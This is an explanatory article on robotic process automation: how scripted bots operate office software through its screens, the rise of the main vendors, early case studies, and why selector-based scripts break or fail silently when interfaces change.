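# Robotic process automation and learned computer-use agents: why scripted desktop automation broke, and what learned agents change

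## Automating work through the screen

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that does office work by operating other programs through their screens, following a fixed sequence of actions that a person wrote or recorded beforehand. A "robot" in RPA is one software licence rather than a physical machine (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015, *The IT Function and Robotic Process Automation*), and a running instance of a script is usually called a "bot". Large companies began adopting RPA in the 2000s, mostly for back-office work in fields such as telecommunications, banking and health care. Since 2024 they have also been able to use computer-use agents, which are AI models that read the screen, choose the next click or keystroke, and repeat until the task is done. Both scripts and agents work through interfaces designed for people, which causes many of their problems.

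### The invoice clerk

Each time a supplier emails an invoice to a firm's accounts department, a clerk opens the attachment and finds the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date and the amount. The clerk then switches to the accounting program, opens the form for a new invoice, types in the four values and presses Save. If the supplier is missing from the list or the amount looks odd, the clerk asks somebody.

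Willcocks and colleagues use the term "swivel chair" work for tasks in which a person takes input from one system, applies some rules to it, and enters the result in another. The second system is often an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the large program a company uses for its accounts and orders. In their example, a personnel officer may have to log on to a dozen systems to arrange everything from payroll to a parking pass for a new employee. In *Robotic Process Automation*, van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl describe the same problem at universities, where the finance and teaching systems are not connected, so people act as the "glue" between them.

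A clerk who spends five minutes on each invoice gets through 90 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which may be too few to justify automating the work. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) reports that the British mobile operator, an early RPA customer, automated a process only if that saved at least three full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. The firm in this example therefore has three clerks and 270 invoices a day.

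### Through an API or through the screen

An application programming interface (API) is a documented way for one program to call another directly, without using its screen. If the accounting program has one, a programmer can write a small program that takes the four values from the email and sends them in a single request, each under its own label. The accounting program then files the invoice or returns an error.

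The other way to automate the work is to give a bot a user name and password and have it log in, open the form, type, and press Save, as the clerk does.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, compare AI agents that call a program's API with agents that work through its screen, and most of what they find applies to scripts too. Booking a one-hour meeting in an online calendar takes one API call. Doing it through the screen means opening the page, finding the day, filling in the fields and clicking to confirm. The API route is faster. It is also easier to secure, because an administrator can grant or refuse each function separately, and it stays reliable as long as the program's maker keeps the API stable. Each extra step on the screen adds a chance of failure. If a task takes twelve steps and each succeeds 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, only about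 94% of runs finish correctly.

The advantage of automating through the screen is that a bot can in principle operate any program that a person can. This mattered because many of the programs firms wanted to link offered no other way to connect them. *Abmash* (2013), a paper on linking old web applications, describes how an IT department dealing with an application that had no API had to choose between changing its source code and hiring people to fill in the forms. *A Data-Driven Framework for Identifying and Prioritizing RPA Opportunities in Healthcare Processes* (2026) still recommends the big RPA platforms for older hospital systems that expose no API, while newer systems connect through their APIs.

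Even where a direct connection is possible in theory, it usually costs too much or runs into licensing trouble, according to *A Pilot Study of a Human-Readable Robotic Process Automation Language* (2023). Some of the screens also belong to other companies. A large customer may insist that a firm look up payments on the customer's web portal, and the firm cannot add an API to that site. Makers of mobile apps often restrict outside access to keep control of their products, Zhang and colleagues note.

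Small requests from the accounts department also waited behind everything else in the IT department's queue. Willcocks and colleagues estimated that keeping existing systems running took between 30 and 70 percent of IT departments' effort and costs. A manager at Leeds Building Society, a British mortgage lender, told them that changes that used to take nine to 18 months took six to eight weeks with RPA. Business staff could build the scripts themselves after a few weeks' training.

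O2 came closest to testing the two routes side by side. In 2010 it automated SIM swaps, which move a customer's number to a new SIM card, once with RPA and once with a business process management system, in which developers build workflows on a program's internal logic rather than its screens. Both attempts succeeded, RPA within two weeks and the other system within three. For ten processes, O2 expected RPA to pay for itself in 10 months and the other system in up to three years. It forecast a three-year gain of nearly £1 million from RPA and none from the other system.

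Lacity and colleagues attribute the gap to staffing. The management system needed developers, whereas O2 could reassign back-office staff to RPA without affecting the department's budget. Their time still cost money, but they were already on the payroll. Blue Prism, whose RPA software O2 bought, sponsored the research. Still, O2 later reported a payback period of 12 months, close to the forecast.

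A company can combine direct integration, RPA and manual work. Van der Aalst and colleagues point out that about 20 percent of case types usually account for 80 percent of the volume. Those common types are worth a proper connection between systems. People still handle the rarest cases, and RPA fits the middle, where the work repeats but not often enough to justify the cost of integration. At the invoice firm, the ten biggest suppliers might send their bills over a direct data link, while several hundred small ones keep emailing theirs. A single script can also use both methods, fetching the supplier's record through an API and then typing the invoice into a form that has no API.

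### What a program can read from a screen

A clerk looking at a form sees a button marked Save, but the information a program gets about that button depends mostly on the kind of software it is automating.

Mainframe applications show plain text in a fixed grid, usually inside a window that imitates an old terminal. IBM provides a programming interface that lets another program read the characters in the grid and send keystrokes back. The grid ranges from 24 rows of 80 columns to 62 rows of 160. HCL Software's *Copy Presentation Space to String (8)*, which documents one function of the interface, numbers the positions from 1 at the top left corner. If an invoice number starts at row 6, column 20 on the smallest grid, its position is 5 × 80 + 20 = 420, and a script can request ten characters from there. It gets the exact text without having to recognize letter shapes. But if the program's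 owner adds a line at the top of the screen, the invoice number moves and the script reads whatever is now at position 420.

For Windows programs and web pages, the operating system or browser exposes an element tree, a structured list of the windows, buttons and fields on display. On Windows, the tree exists largely for screen readers, which read the display aloud to blind users, but test scripts use it too. Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview* describes a tree with the desktop as its root. Below the desktop would come the accounting program's window, then the form, then the form's fields and Save button. Each element has a type, such as button or check box, properties such as a name, and one or more "control patterns", which are the operations it supports. A drop-down list, for instance, can be expanded and have one of its items selected.

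A script can therefore ask for the button named Save and press it, wherever it is on the screen. Windows translates the labels from different toolkits into a single Name property, so the script depends less on which toolkit the accounting program's developers used. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) treats this way of finding elements as RPA's main advance over the older "screen scrapers", which recorded and replayed exact mouse movements. The stored description that picks one element out of the tree is called a selector, and selectors later caused much of the trouble with scripts.

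Many firms run a program on a central server and send an image of its window to the clerk's computer, often with software from Citrix. The accounting program looks the same to the clerk, but the clerk's computer receives only a single image with no buttons in it. Ordinary bots cannot recognise what is in that image, according to the RPA vendor UiPath, which sells a remedy. The script has to match small stored images against the screen or use optical character recognition, which turns pictures of letters into text. UiPath's *About Image and Text Automation* recommends these methods for virtual machines, where a script cannot find selectors in the normal way.

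Computer-use agents rely heavily on pixels because they are available for any program, but pixels are also the hardest of the three to read. In *More resilient UI automation in Citrix environments* (2022), Microsoft acknowledged that image recognition works on any system but is less reliable. Its solution was to install a small program inside the remote environment.

### Attended and unattended bots

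An attended bot runs on a worker's computer while the worker is there, and the worker usually starts it. An accounts clerk might open an emailed invoice, check that it is genuine, and start a bot that fills in a form. The clerk can glance at the result before pressing Save.

An unattended bot runs on a separate computer or a server, either on a schedule or when another system triggers it, so it could work through the invoice mailbox at two in the morning. Microsoft's *Run unattended desktop flows* describes how Power Automate, the company's automation product, signs in to the machine by itself, does the work in a remote session, signs out and reports what it did. Nobody makes decisions during the run, apart from any approvals the firm has built in.

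Microsoft's *Attended and unattended scenarios* uses expense claims to show how a firm might divide work between attended and unattended bots. Sending out the approval result and archiving the report can run unattended, but reimbursement might be better attended, because the employee in charge may want to check the bank details first. The division is sensible, but it reduces the savings, since an attended bot still needs a person at the computer. By April 2015, O2 had more than 160 bots on virtual machines handling between 400,000 and 500,000 transactions a month, or roughly 2,500 to 3,000 per bot, too many for people to check every one before it went through.

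### Visible stops and silent errors

Automation can fail by stopping. The script looks for the Save button, finds nothing that matches, and ends with an error message. The invoice it was processing becomes an exception, a case that the script cannot handle and passes to a person. Firms plan for exceptions. At Leeds Building Society, bots completed 98 percent of first assessments for mortgages but only 70 percent of cases in a savings process, a rate the lender had expected. For electronic identity searches, it counted 9 percent "business" exceptions and 4 percent "system" exceptions. In RPA, business exceptions are cases that fall outside the rules, and system exceptions are software faults.

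A silent error is a wrong result that the automation reports as a success. When customers could first order the iPhone in advance from O2, some were so keen that they ordered several times. A clerk would probably have guessed that each customer wanted one phone, but the bot shipped a phone for every order. It reported no error because every step had worked. O2 had to add what its back-office head, Wayne Butterfield, called "common sense" rules, which nobody had needed to write down while people did the job. Such rules cover only the mistakes that somebody has thought of. An API would not have helped either, because the problem was in the orders themselves.

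Automation that works through the screen can enter wrong data without reporting an error. Suppose a script finds fields by their position, and an update to the accounting program swaps the invoice date and due date fields. The script then types each date into the wrong box. Both boxes accept any date, so the save succeeds and the log shows another invoice entered. An API request would have avoided this error because it labels each date, regardless of the form's layout.

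A silent error does more damage than a stoppage because it has time to spread. In an invented example, a bot enters 270 invoices a day. If it stops at nine in the morning and somebody notices within the hour, at worst the clerks type in that day's invoices by hand, which is three days' work for one person, and someone repairs the script. If it instead enters the dates wrongly and nobody notices for 20 working days, until a supplier calls about a late payment, the firm has 5,400 invoices to check. At two minutes each, that takes 180 hours, or 24 working days for one clerk, before anyone corrects an entry, pays a late fee or apologises to a supplier. The damage grows with each day the error goes unnoticed, and nobody is watching an unattended bot. Van der Aalst and colleagues warned that bots could begin making wrong decisions when circumstances change, that this might go undetected for some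 time, and that the results could be disastrous.

Software vendors change their screens often, usually when it suits them. If a new version of an accounting program moves the Save button and renames a field, an API request will normally still work. A script that operates the screen may stop, or it may continue in the wrong place. A computer-use agent reads the new screen and may well find the button, but the firm pays for the model's work at every step, and the agent can also press the wrong thing. It matters how often each of these happens and whether the customer, the vendor, or the clerk who has to sort it out bears the consequences.

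## How robotic process automation was built and sold, 2001 to 2018

People wrote programs to operate other programs' screens decades before anyone sold RPA. TechTarget's *The evolution of RPA, from macros to process transformation* traces the idea to the macros of the 1950s, which let a programmer write one instruction in place of several. On office computers, "macro" later came to mean steps that a user records or writes once and replays, often in a spreadsheet. An accounts clerk could use one to tidy a column of invoice amounts, but a recorded macro normally worked only inside the spreadsheet, so the clerk still had to type the amounts into the accounting program.

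Screen scraping moved data from one program to another. In the early 1980s banks began writing software to capture figures from financial data services such as Reuters and Quotron, and vendors later sold tools for copying data from mainframe screens into web applications. Neil Wright of Blue Prism, the oldest of the three main RPA vendors, told Lacity and colleagues that a scraper "fell in a heap" if anyone touched the screen while it was replaying its recording.

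Wright was selling the replacement, but the IT staff at O2 disliked the older tools as much as he did, and they assumed that Blue Prism was another one. Wayne Butterfield, who ran the trial there, remembers them comparing it to the work of "keyboard warriors in darkened rooms", whose unsupported macros often needed attention to keep running.

Software testers also had tools that pressed a program's buttons automatically to check that it still worked. John Cottongim, who co-founded an automation company, told TechTarget that a second wave of automation grew out of these tools, and that Blue Prism started the third. RPA vendors mostly added ways to manage scripts, so a firm could run many of them from one place, keep passwords out of them, and look up what each had done. In the early days, Cottongim said, a password vault and a usable control room were enough to make a product stand out.

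### Three vendors and a name

Alastair Bathgate and David Moss founded Blue Prism in Britain in 2001. They first wrote custom software for financial firms, in areas such as debt recovery, according to an interview in Future of Sourcing. Pat Geary, the company's long-time head of marketing, says that by 2007 it had worked out how to connect other software to any program through its screen. It then spent four years hardening the product with large customers such as Barclays, O2 and the energy company npower, according to Edison Group's *Executive interview*. Blue Prism's bots ran on central servers, which made them easier for IT departments to accept than macros on individual PCs.

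Automation Anywhere began in 2003 as Tethys Solutions, with the slogan "a bot on every desktop". Its co-founder Mihir Shukla admits that most early bots could handle only single tasks, not whole processes.

UiPath was founded in Bucharest in 2005 as DeskOver. Its ten people first made a code library that other software companies built into their products. One use was to let people double-click a word anywhere on the screen and see its definition. To do this, the library had to read text from almost any Windows program, which a bot also has to do. Daniel Dines, a co-founder, says the company changed course when a customer showed it how to use the library for data entry. UiPath won a contract from Blue Prism and released its own RPA product by 2013. That year an outsourcing company used it to automate more than 50 processes for one client.

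The vendors gave all three accounts years later, after they had succeeded. O2's tender in 2010 gives a better idea of how small the market was. Of the six companies that replied, only Blue Prism offered RPA. The other five proposed business process management systems, the kind O2 already had.

The name dates from 2012, and more than one party claims credit for it. That October, *Robotic Automation Emerges as a Threat to Traditional Low-Cost Outsourcing* (Fersht and Slaby, 2012), a report from the outsourcing research firm HfS Research, presented Blue Prism to companies that were sending clerical work to India. TechTarget credits Phil Fersht with the phrase "robotic automation", but the report attributes it to Blue Prism. Geary says he added "process" later that year to link the product to business process outsourcing, the practice of paying another company to do back-office work.

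A writer for the LSE business blog later said the term "robotic process automation" was coined for marketing purposes, and it was effective marketing. In a comment on the blog post that publicised the HfS report, a reader who worked for a competing vendor objected that screen automation had been around for more than a decade. O2 had used Blue Prism for about two years before the category had a name.

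### One invoice through the system

Suppose a stationery supplier emails the invoice firm bill number 8841 for £412.50. The firm's RPA system follows the design that Fersht and Slaby described for Blue Prism in 2012. Other vendors use different names for much the same parts.

Before the bot can run, an analyst from the accounts department must build it in the studio, the program for designing workflows. In Blue Prism, the analyst first clicks on every field and button the bot will need in the accounting program, and the studio stores a selector for each. Next, the analyst draws small flowcharts for actions such as opening a new invoice form or saving it. A larger flowchart then joins these actions with the firm's rules, for instance that an invoice from an unknown supplier goes to a person. Other workflows can reuse the small flowcharts, so if the form changes, the analyst can correct one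 of them without redrawing every process that depends on it. Many products also let the user record the steps and edit the recording.

The robot is the program that carries out the workflow, usually on a virtual machine in a data centre. It takes instructions from a central server, which Blue Prism calls the Control Room. In *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015), a Blue Prism manager compares the server to a team leader who checks that everyone has turned up and then hands out the work. Xchanging was a British company that did back-office work for insurers, among other clients. The server needs enough capacity for the number of robots it controls. At O2, the controlling machine could handle 20 robots but failed when the number quadrupled.

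Invoice 8841 reaches the robot through a work queue, a list with one row for each item. Scripts of this period could extract the four values from a document only if the position of each value was specified in advance, and several hundred small suppliers lay out their invoices differently. Xchanging had the same problem with insurance brokers' files, so it had a person copy the data into a standard template first. If the invoice firm does the same, a clerk spends perhaps a minute on each invoice, and the data goes from the template into the queue.

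The server starts the robot at eight in the evening. The robot locks the first row so that a second robot cannot enter the same invoice, then marks the row as done when it finishes. If it crashes after pressing Save but before marking the row, the robot may enter the invoice twice, so a careful analyst has it search for the invoice number before typing anything.

The robot logs in to the accounting program with a user name and password from the credential store, an encrypted list kept apart from the workflows. The analyst who drew the flowchart never needs to see the password.

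The robot opens the form and looks for the stationery supplier, which is new and not on the list. Following the rule, it closes the form and moves invoice 8841 to the exception queue with the reason "supplier not found". If the accounting program had failed to respond, the robot would probably have tried again a few times. In the morning a clerk checks that the supplier is genuine, adds it to the list and returns the invoice to the work queue. The next night the robot enters the four values, presses Save and marks the row as done.

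The log records each action with its time and result, including the failed first attempt. Auditors can use it to see which person or bot entered an invoice. It also shows where a bot wastes time. One outsourcing company that Fersht and Slaby interviewed found that 45 seconds of each four-minute transaction were spent waiting for another system. Paul Donaldson, who led the project at Xchanging, used such records to look for ways to shorten a bot's login and logout by as little as five seconds.

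### The sales case

Blue Prism had to persuade both operations and IT departments that RPA would meet their needs. One of its brochures describes operations managers who are tired of waiting for IT and sometimes turn to unofficial fixes, and IT managers who dislike those fixes because their department does not control them.

The first promise was that existing systems would not have to change. The bot logs in like an employee, so the accounting program's own checks and access rules still apply. A manager at a European energy supplier makes the same point in *Mature Capabilities in the Energy Sector* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015). The promise was broadly true, but bots do not behave exactly like employees. O2's pilot entered transactions so quickly that the fraud and security team searched for an intruder. Butterfield had not told the IT department about the test, and he nearly lost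 his job.

Vendors also promised that business staff could build bots without programmers. At O2, two back-office employees took a week's course, worked beside a Blue Prism consultant for about a month, and were nearly independent after 12 weeks. With one more colleague, they automated 15 core processes. But the infrastructure still needed IT specialists. O2's bots at first ran two to three times slower than people, and the company took about 16 weeks to fix its servers and databases. Blue Prism told Xchanging it would need no IT specialists, but 20 people worked on the project at various times, half of them from the technology department. Geary himself warned that after a two-day course, somebody working without IT oversight could be "dangerous very quickly".

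The price caught people's attention. Fersht and Slaby put the yearly cost of an office worker at $80,000 in a rich country and $30,000 offshore, against $15,000 or less for a robot. The blog post accompanying their report, Horses for Sources' *Greetings from Robotistan, outsourcing’s cheapest new destination*, imagined a conversation in which a manager turns down India for a cheaper country called Robotistan. Xchanging heard that a robot would cost a third as much as an offshore worker. Yet in an interview for the same study, Geary said that Blue Prism's aim in practice was to match offshore prices at worst, while being faster and more accurate. Xchanging saved 11 to 30 percent, depending on the process.

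Buyers expected to recover their money within a year. The companies in the HfS report often approved a pilot only if its forecast benefit within 12 months was at least twice its cost.

The invoice firm's payback period depends heavily on where its clerks work. They still spend a minute on each of 270 templates a day. If one invoice in ten also becomes an exception that takes five minutes, the two jobs take 6.75 hours a day, or 0.9 of a clerk, so the bot saves 2.1 of the three clerks. Suppose the bot costs $80,000 to build, a mobile operator's estimate for a larger project in the HfS report, and $15,000 a year to run. If each clerk costs $80,000 a year, the firm gets its money back in just over six months. With offshore clerks at $30,000, it takes 20 months. O2 would have rejected the project in either case because it saves fewer than three full-time equivalents. These figures exclude repairs.

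A firm gains financially from automating clerical work only if it then employs fewer people or gives the clerks other useful work. The saving was easier to see when the work had been outsourced. O2 paid its Indian provider largely on the basis of hourly wages, so fewer hours of work reduced its bill.

### A licence for each robot

Vendors mostly charged per bot. Each licence covered one running bot, so a firm needed two licences to run two bots at the same time. But one bot could run any number of workflows one after another on a single licence.

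This rewards a firm for keeping each bot busy. If the invoice bot works three times as fast as a clerk, as the bots did at the outsourcing company in the HfS report, it needs 100 seconds per invoice and finishes all 270 in seven and a half hours. The licence then goes unused for the rest of the day unless the firm has other work for the bot. Donaldson had every Xchanging robot set up to run any process and was amazed that other companies did not.

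Reported replacement rates suggest that many robots stood idle or spent much of their time waiting for slow systems. A robot running day and night at a clerk's speed would do 168 hours of work a week, as much as about four and a half people working 37.5 hours each. Fersht and Slaby gave 1.7 people per robot as typical, and the energy supplier counted two. Only the mobile operator in the HfS report, whose description fits O2, reached 4.5.

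Comparing vendors' prices was hard. HFS Research pointed out that UiPath, Blue Prism and Automation Anywhere bots differed from one another. Customers also could not easily convert a number of bots into a number of transactions or employees.

Vendors earned steady income from licences. Blue Prism listed on the London stock market in March 2016, valued at about £48.5 million. Its *Full Year Results for the Year Ended 31 October 2017* (2018) show revenue of £24.5 million, up from £9.6 million a year earlier, with 90 percent of it from recurring licences. The company went from 153 customers to 477. Consultancies and other partners, including Accenture, Deloitte and EY, brought in all the new customers.

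By October 2017, Blue Prism's licence income was £2.8 million a month, or about £70,000 a year per customer. At HfS's 2012 prices, that would pay for six to nine robots. This estimate is rough because prices may have changed and partners may have kept a share, but it suggests that most customers were still small users. BNY Mellon, which installed 222 robots in its first year, was an exception. Blue Prism was spending heavily to grow, and its adjusted loss for the year widened from £4.7 million to £8.3 million.

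Investors were nevertheless enthusiastic, valuing UiPath at $1.1 billion in March 2018 and $3 billion that September, although valuations across the sector later fell. In June 2018, *The Forrester Wave* (Le Clair, 2018) compared 15 RPA vendors and ranked UiPath, Automation Anywhere and Blue Prism highest.

### The early success cases

Much of the published evidence came from Mary Lacity of the University of Missouri–St. Louis and Leslie Willcocks of the London School of Economics. In 2015 they wrote a series of case studies with Andrew Craig, with Blue Prism as launch sponsor. Three of the studies each give figures for a whole company.

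| Company | Processes automated | Robots | Transactions a month | Reported return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica O2 | 15 | over 160 | 400,000–500,000 | Payback in 12 months; 650–800% over three years |
| Xchanging | 14 | 27 | 120,000 | Costs 11–30% lower, depending on the process |
| Unnamed European energy supplier | about 25 | 300 | 1 million | Payback in 12 months; 200% in one year |

Nearly all of these numbers came from people with a stake in the projects. At O2 the main source was Butterfield, and at Xchanging it was Donaldson, who had since become the company's product manager for robotic automation. Blue Prism's staff supplied much of the commentary. The energy supplier is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check its figures. The interviewees in the HfS report had championed Blue Prism inside their companies.

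Some of the figures do not fit together. The energy supplier reported both a 12-month payback and a 200 percent return within 12 months, but a project that needs a year to earn back its cost has made no profit by the end of that year. Elsewhere, the same study gives 200 percent as the average reduction in costs, but a cost cannot fall by more than 100 percent. O2's two figures can both be right only if savings grew several times over after the first year while spending grew much less, which may have happened, since the company went from 20 robots to more than 160.

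At Xchanging, a robot called Poppy checked and created the notes that insurance brokers use to submit premiums. Willcocks and colleagues report that it handled 500 notes in around 30 minutes, but also that it took five minutes to handle 25, a rate at which 500 would take 100 minutes. Several robots may have shared the larger batch. The published paper still has two question marks after its figure of 120,000 cases a month, and Donaldson gave a figure of about 70,000 in an interview that April.

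These inconsistencies make the exact returns unreliable, but the bots still appear to have saved work. Even by the slower figure, Poppy took 12 seconds on a note that had taken a person five minutes. O2's Indian provider had about 250 people on back-office work in early 2015, and the company estimated that it would have needed nearly 500 without the bots.

Bots often accounted for only part of an improvement. The energy supplier cut its backlog of late bills by more than two thirds, but it had also hired hundreds of extra staff to deal with them. At Xchanging, the bots completed 93 percent of cases and staff handled the rest. The company made nobody redundant, so much of its gain came from the same number of staff getting more work done.

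The cases also come from companies willing to talk about a success, and companies whose projects stalled had less reason to invite researchers in. Willcocks discussed 13 such studies in an Outsourcing Journal interview, *The IT Function and RPA*. He said the business benefits were considerable but take-up had been surprisingly slow before it sped up in 2016.

### The tasks that suited bots

The researchers and their interviewees largely agreed on what to automate. A good candidate was a high-volume task with clear rules and few exceptions, and the company already knew what it cost to do by hand. It helped if the task made employees move between several systems, because connecting those systems directly would have been expensive.

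A task could be long, provided each step followed a rule. O2 mostly picked simple jobs with at least 1,000 transactions a week, but Butterfield thought automating a complicated job could also pay off at 30 transactions a day if each one took a person long enough. The invoice firm's 1,350 bills a week are enough by either standard, although the template work spoils the saving.

Customers and meter readers sent the energy supplier thousands of readings a day, and its mainframe rejected any that looked wrong, such as one lower than the previous quarter's. Between 25 and 30 people handled the rejected readings. The company gave the corrections that followed fixed rules to bots and left the ones that needed judgement to people. It expected to need about 60 percent fewer staff for the work.

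The screens also had to stay the same. The early users Fersht and Slaby interviewed looked for systems they expected to go 12 to 18 months without major changes. That is a short time for accounting or billing software, and a process could easily last longer. The energy supplier planned to retire its meter-reading bots when a new enterprise resource planning system replaced most of the old mainframe's functions. But the new system still required many manual steps, so the supplier brought bots back to do the same job on the new screens.

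## Why scripts broke when the screen changed

The energy supplier replaced a whole system, so it had to prepare its bots for new screens. Much smaller changes also stopped bots, including some that no clerk would notice. A script finds a button by matching a stored description of it, and if the description no longer fits, the script has no other way to find the button.

### How a selector finds a button

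UiPath's *About Selectors* describes a selector as a short piece of XML, a text format in which each item has named values, called attributes. The first item describes the program's top window, the last describes the element the script is meant to find, and any in between describe the panels that contain that element.

Suppose the accounting program is called Ledger. For the Save button on its invoice form, the studio might store this:

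```
<wnd app='ledger.exe' title='Ledger 4.2 - New invoice' />
<uia automationid='btnSave' name='Save' role='button' />
```

The first line, the window part, makes the script look for a window that belongs to the program file ledger.exe and has exactly this title. The second line, the element part, makes it look inside that window for a button with the label Save and the ID btnSave. Ledger's developers chose the ID when they wrote the form, and users never see it.

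All of these attributes have to match. UiPath calls a selector strict when it matches exactly one element on the screen. Its newer tools store the window part of the selector once and add it to the element part for every step in that window. This saves work, but a wrong window title then stops all of those steps.

Window titles change easily. When the vendor releases Ledger 4.3, the title no longer matches the one in the script, so the script cannot find the window. In a thread on UiPath's user forum, *Does the Workflow Analyzer have check for "hard reference" selectors?*, a developer complains of the same problem with browser tabs whose names change, for instance when a patch alters a version number.

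The usual fix is a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any text. In UiPath, a question mark replaces one character and an asterisk replaces any number, so `title='Ledger * - New invoice'` matches every version of the title. The analyst can also point to the same field in two windows with different titles, and UiPath adds the wildcard to the selector. But a broader pattern such as `title='Ledger*'` also matches the credit note window, so the script may save the wrong document if both windows are open.

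Some programs give their elements new IDs each time they start. A selector that includes such an ID stops working when the program restarts, so the analyst has to leave the ID out and rely on something more stable.

If two elements have the same attributes, the selector can tell them apart by their order. Suppose Ledger's buttons had icons but no labels or IDs. The analyst could add `idx='2'`, a position index that picks the second button. UiPath's *Large idx in Selectors* describes an automatic check that flags high index values, because the order can change and the bot may then select the wrong element. Even with an index, a selector can match more than one element. In *UiPath locator does not recognize IDX='1' in locator string*, chuck.jowett describes a bot that was meant to click 25 identical buttons in turn but stopped with an error because several elements matched.

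### Five changes to the Save button

Ledger's invoice form has two buttons, Cancel and then Save. The table compares three scripts that press Save. One uses the selector above, one picks the second button in the window by index, and one clicks a fixed point on the screen, as the old screen scrapers did.

| Change to the form | ID and label | Second button | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor renames Save to Post | Stops | Works | Works |
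| Save gets a new ID but looks the same | Stops | Works | Works |
| Save and Cancel swap places | Works | Presses Cancel | Presses Cancel |
| A pop-up covers the form | Usually stops | Usually stops | Clicks on the pop-up |
| The form loads slowly | Waits, then stops | May press the wrong button | Clicks too early |

Changing a button's label or ID stops a script that uses both to find the button, though a clerk would cope with the new label and never see the ID. Cruder scripts, which click fixed positions on the screen, survive these changes but fail when the buttons move. Such a script may click Cancel instead of Save. If Cancel also closes the form and the script treats a closed form as a sign of success, it marks the invoice as done even though nobody has entered it.

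A pop-up, such as a request to rate the program, often blocks the form behind it. A script that looks for Save in the element tree can still find it, but its click may not reach the button, so the script will probably fail there or at the next step. A script that clicks a fixed point hits whatever part of the pop-up is there.

When a screen loads slowly, the script with the full selector waits, because RPA tools keep looking for an element until a time limit runs out. That limit can be short. Appian, another automation vendor, recommends three to five seconds for most image searches, and a busy server could easily take longer.

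The analyst could make the selector less likely to break by removing attributes. If it used only the ID, the script would still work after the label changed, and if it used only the label, the script would still work after the ID changed. But each attribute also helps prevent the script from pressing the wrong button. Suppose the vendor adds a Post button for finished invoices and changes the old button, whose ID is still btnSave, to "Save as draft". A script that finds the button by ID alone would then save every invoice as a draft and report success. With the full selector, the script would stop because the label no longer matches. Adding attributes makes the script more likely to stop visibly instead of making a silent error, so a script that often breaks may be safer than one that rarely does.

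Reordered buttons can silently break RPA scripts that rely on position, but a relabelled menu normally makes a script that checks the label stop with an error message. *UFO2* (2025), a paper on a desktop agent, overlooks this difference when it warns that both changes can break scripts silently.

### When the script has only pixels

On a remote desktop, a script gets only a picture of the program, so it has to click at fixed coordinates or search for a stored image of the Save button.

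A button's coordinates depend on the screen's resolution. On a display 1,920 pixels wide, the Save button might be 1,600 pixels from the left edge, a point that does not exist on a display 1,366 pixels wide. In the UiPath forum post *Is there any affect in Web automation, if resolution of screen changes*, Mozammil describes a script that worked at 1920 × 1080 but clicked the wrong thing at 1366 × 768. Windows also lets users enlarge everything on the display. At 125 percent, a button that was 800 pixels from the edge of a window moves to about 1,000.

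Image matching compares pixels, so it also fails when the button looks different. UiPath warns that clicks on images can fail if colours or background details change. In another forum post, *Click on 'image' which changes color*, stphn reports that a program update gave its menu buttons different colours on different machines. None of UiPath's methods for reading elements could detect those buttons, so image matching was the only choice.

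Image matching can fail even when two machines have the same resolution. According to Automation Anywhere's *Screen resolution dependent packages*, a remote machine with a different display driver may draw slightly different pixels, which lowers the match score. The analyst can set the tool to accept a less exact match, but the tool is then more likely to accept a similar-looking button. Ranorex, which sells software-testing tools, lists both missed images and clicks in the wrong place among the common symptoms.

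Unattended bots are especially vulnerable to screen changes, because an analyst builds the script at a desk with a monitor and the bot runs at night on a virtual machine without one. Microsoft notes that some machines switch to a smaller screen size for unattended runs, and the script then cannot find the right elements. Microsoft's *Use image recognition on machines with different screen resolutions* tells customers to give every machine the same resolution and scaling. Power Automate's command for setting the resolution has no effect in remote desktop sessions, which unattended runs use, so an administrator has to edit a configuration file instead.

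Scripts that use selectors can have the same problem if they move the real mouse pointer. In the business program SAP, a script may identify the right button but still put the pointer beside it, because SAP does not always scale properly on high-resolution displays, according to Microsoft.

Microsoft's small program for the remote environment became generally available in October 2022. With UiPath's equivalent, the selector for a Calculator key is the same on Citrix as on a local machine, except for one extra attribute that marks the program as remote. But using either one requires permission to install software on the server, which may belong to a customer or an outsourcing company.

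### What researchers measured

The best figures on how often and why scripts break come from scripts that software testers write for web applications. These scripts use locators, the testers' equivalent of selectors.

For her 2016 thesis, *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, which she also turned into a paper with Gregg Rothermel and Paolo Tonella, Hammoudi collected 453 versions of eight open-source web applications. She recorded tests on the earliest version of each application with Selenium IDE, a tool that records and replays clicks and typing in a browser. She then ran the tests on the next version, noted the cause of every breakage, repaired the tests and added new ones for new features, repeating the process for each later version.

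She found 1,065 breakages, and 73.62 percent came from locators that no longer led to the right element. The table gives the share she found for each cause, with an example of how it might look on the invoice form.

| Cause | Share of breakages | Example on the invoice form |
|---|---|---|
| Changed attribute, such as an ID | 44.5% | btnSave becomes btnPost |
| Changed position among the surrounding panels | 12.3% | The developer puts a new panel around the buttons |
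| Changed order of similar elements | 10.9% | A new button appears before Save |
| Changed visible text | 5.9% | Save becomes Post |
| Values the script enters or expects | 15.2% | The form now requires a cost centre |
| Pop-ups that appear or disappear | 5.0% | A message asks the user to confirm |
| Page reloads | 3.6% | Choosing a supplier now reloads the page |
| Session length | 2.6% | Ledger logs idle users out sooner |

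*WATERFALL*, a later paper by Hammoudi, Rothermel and Stocco on repairing such tests, gives an example of a change to the surrounding panels. A developer puts a login form inside a new container to separate it from some information about the developer. The form's button still works, but its path through the page is now one level longer, so the test cannot find it.

Most tests survived any single update. The 1,065 breakages came from 445 updates, or about 2.4 each, in test suites that ended up with 36 to 57 tests, so very roughly one test in twenty broke per update. If scripts break at that rate, nearly half will have broken after twelve updates.

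The study is limited because Hammoudi wrote all the tests herself, and one locator could count as several breakages if several things about it were wrong. Her count also misses some silent errors, because *WATERFALL*, a paper she wrote with colleagues, defines a breakage as a change in the application that makes a test halt early. In an example from her thesis, a test of a car registration form picks "Male" by its position among the fields. If a developer removes the name field above it, the test picks "Female" and carries on. It halts a few steps later only because it checks for a warning about the missing name. A bot without that check would have submitted the form.

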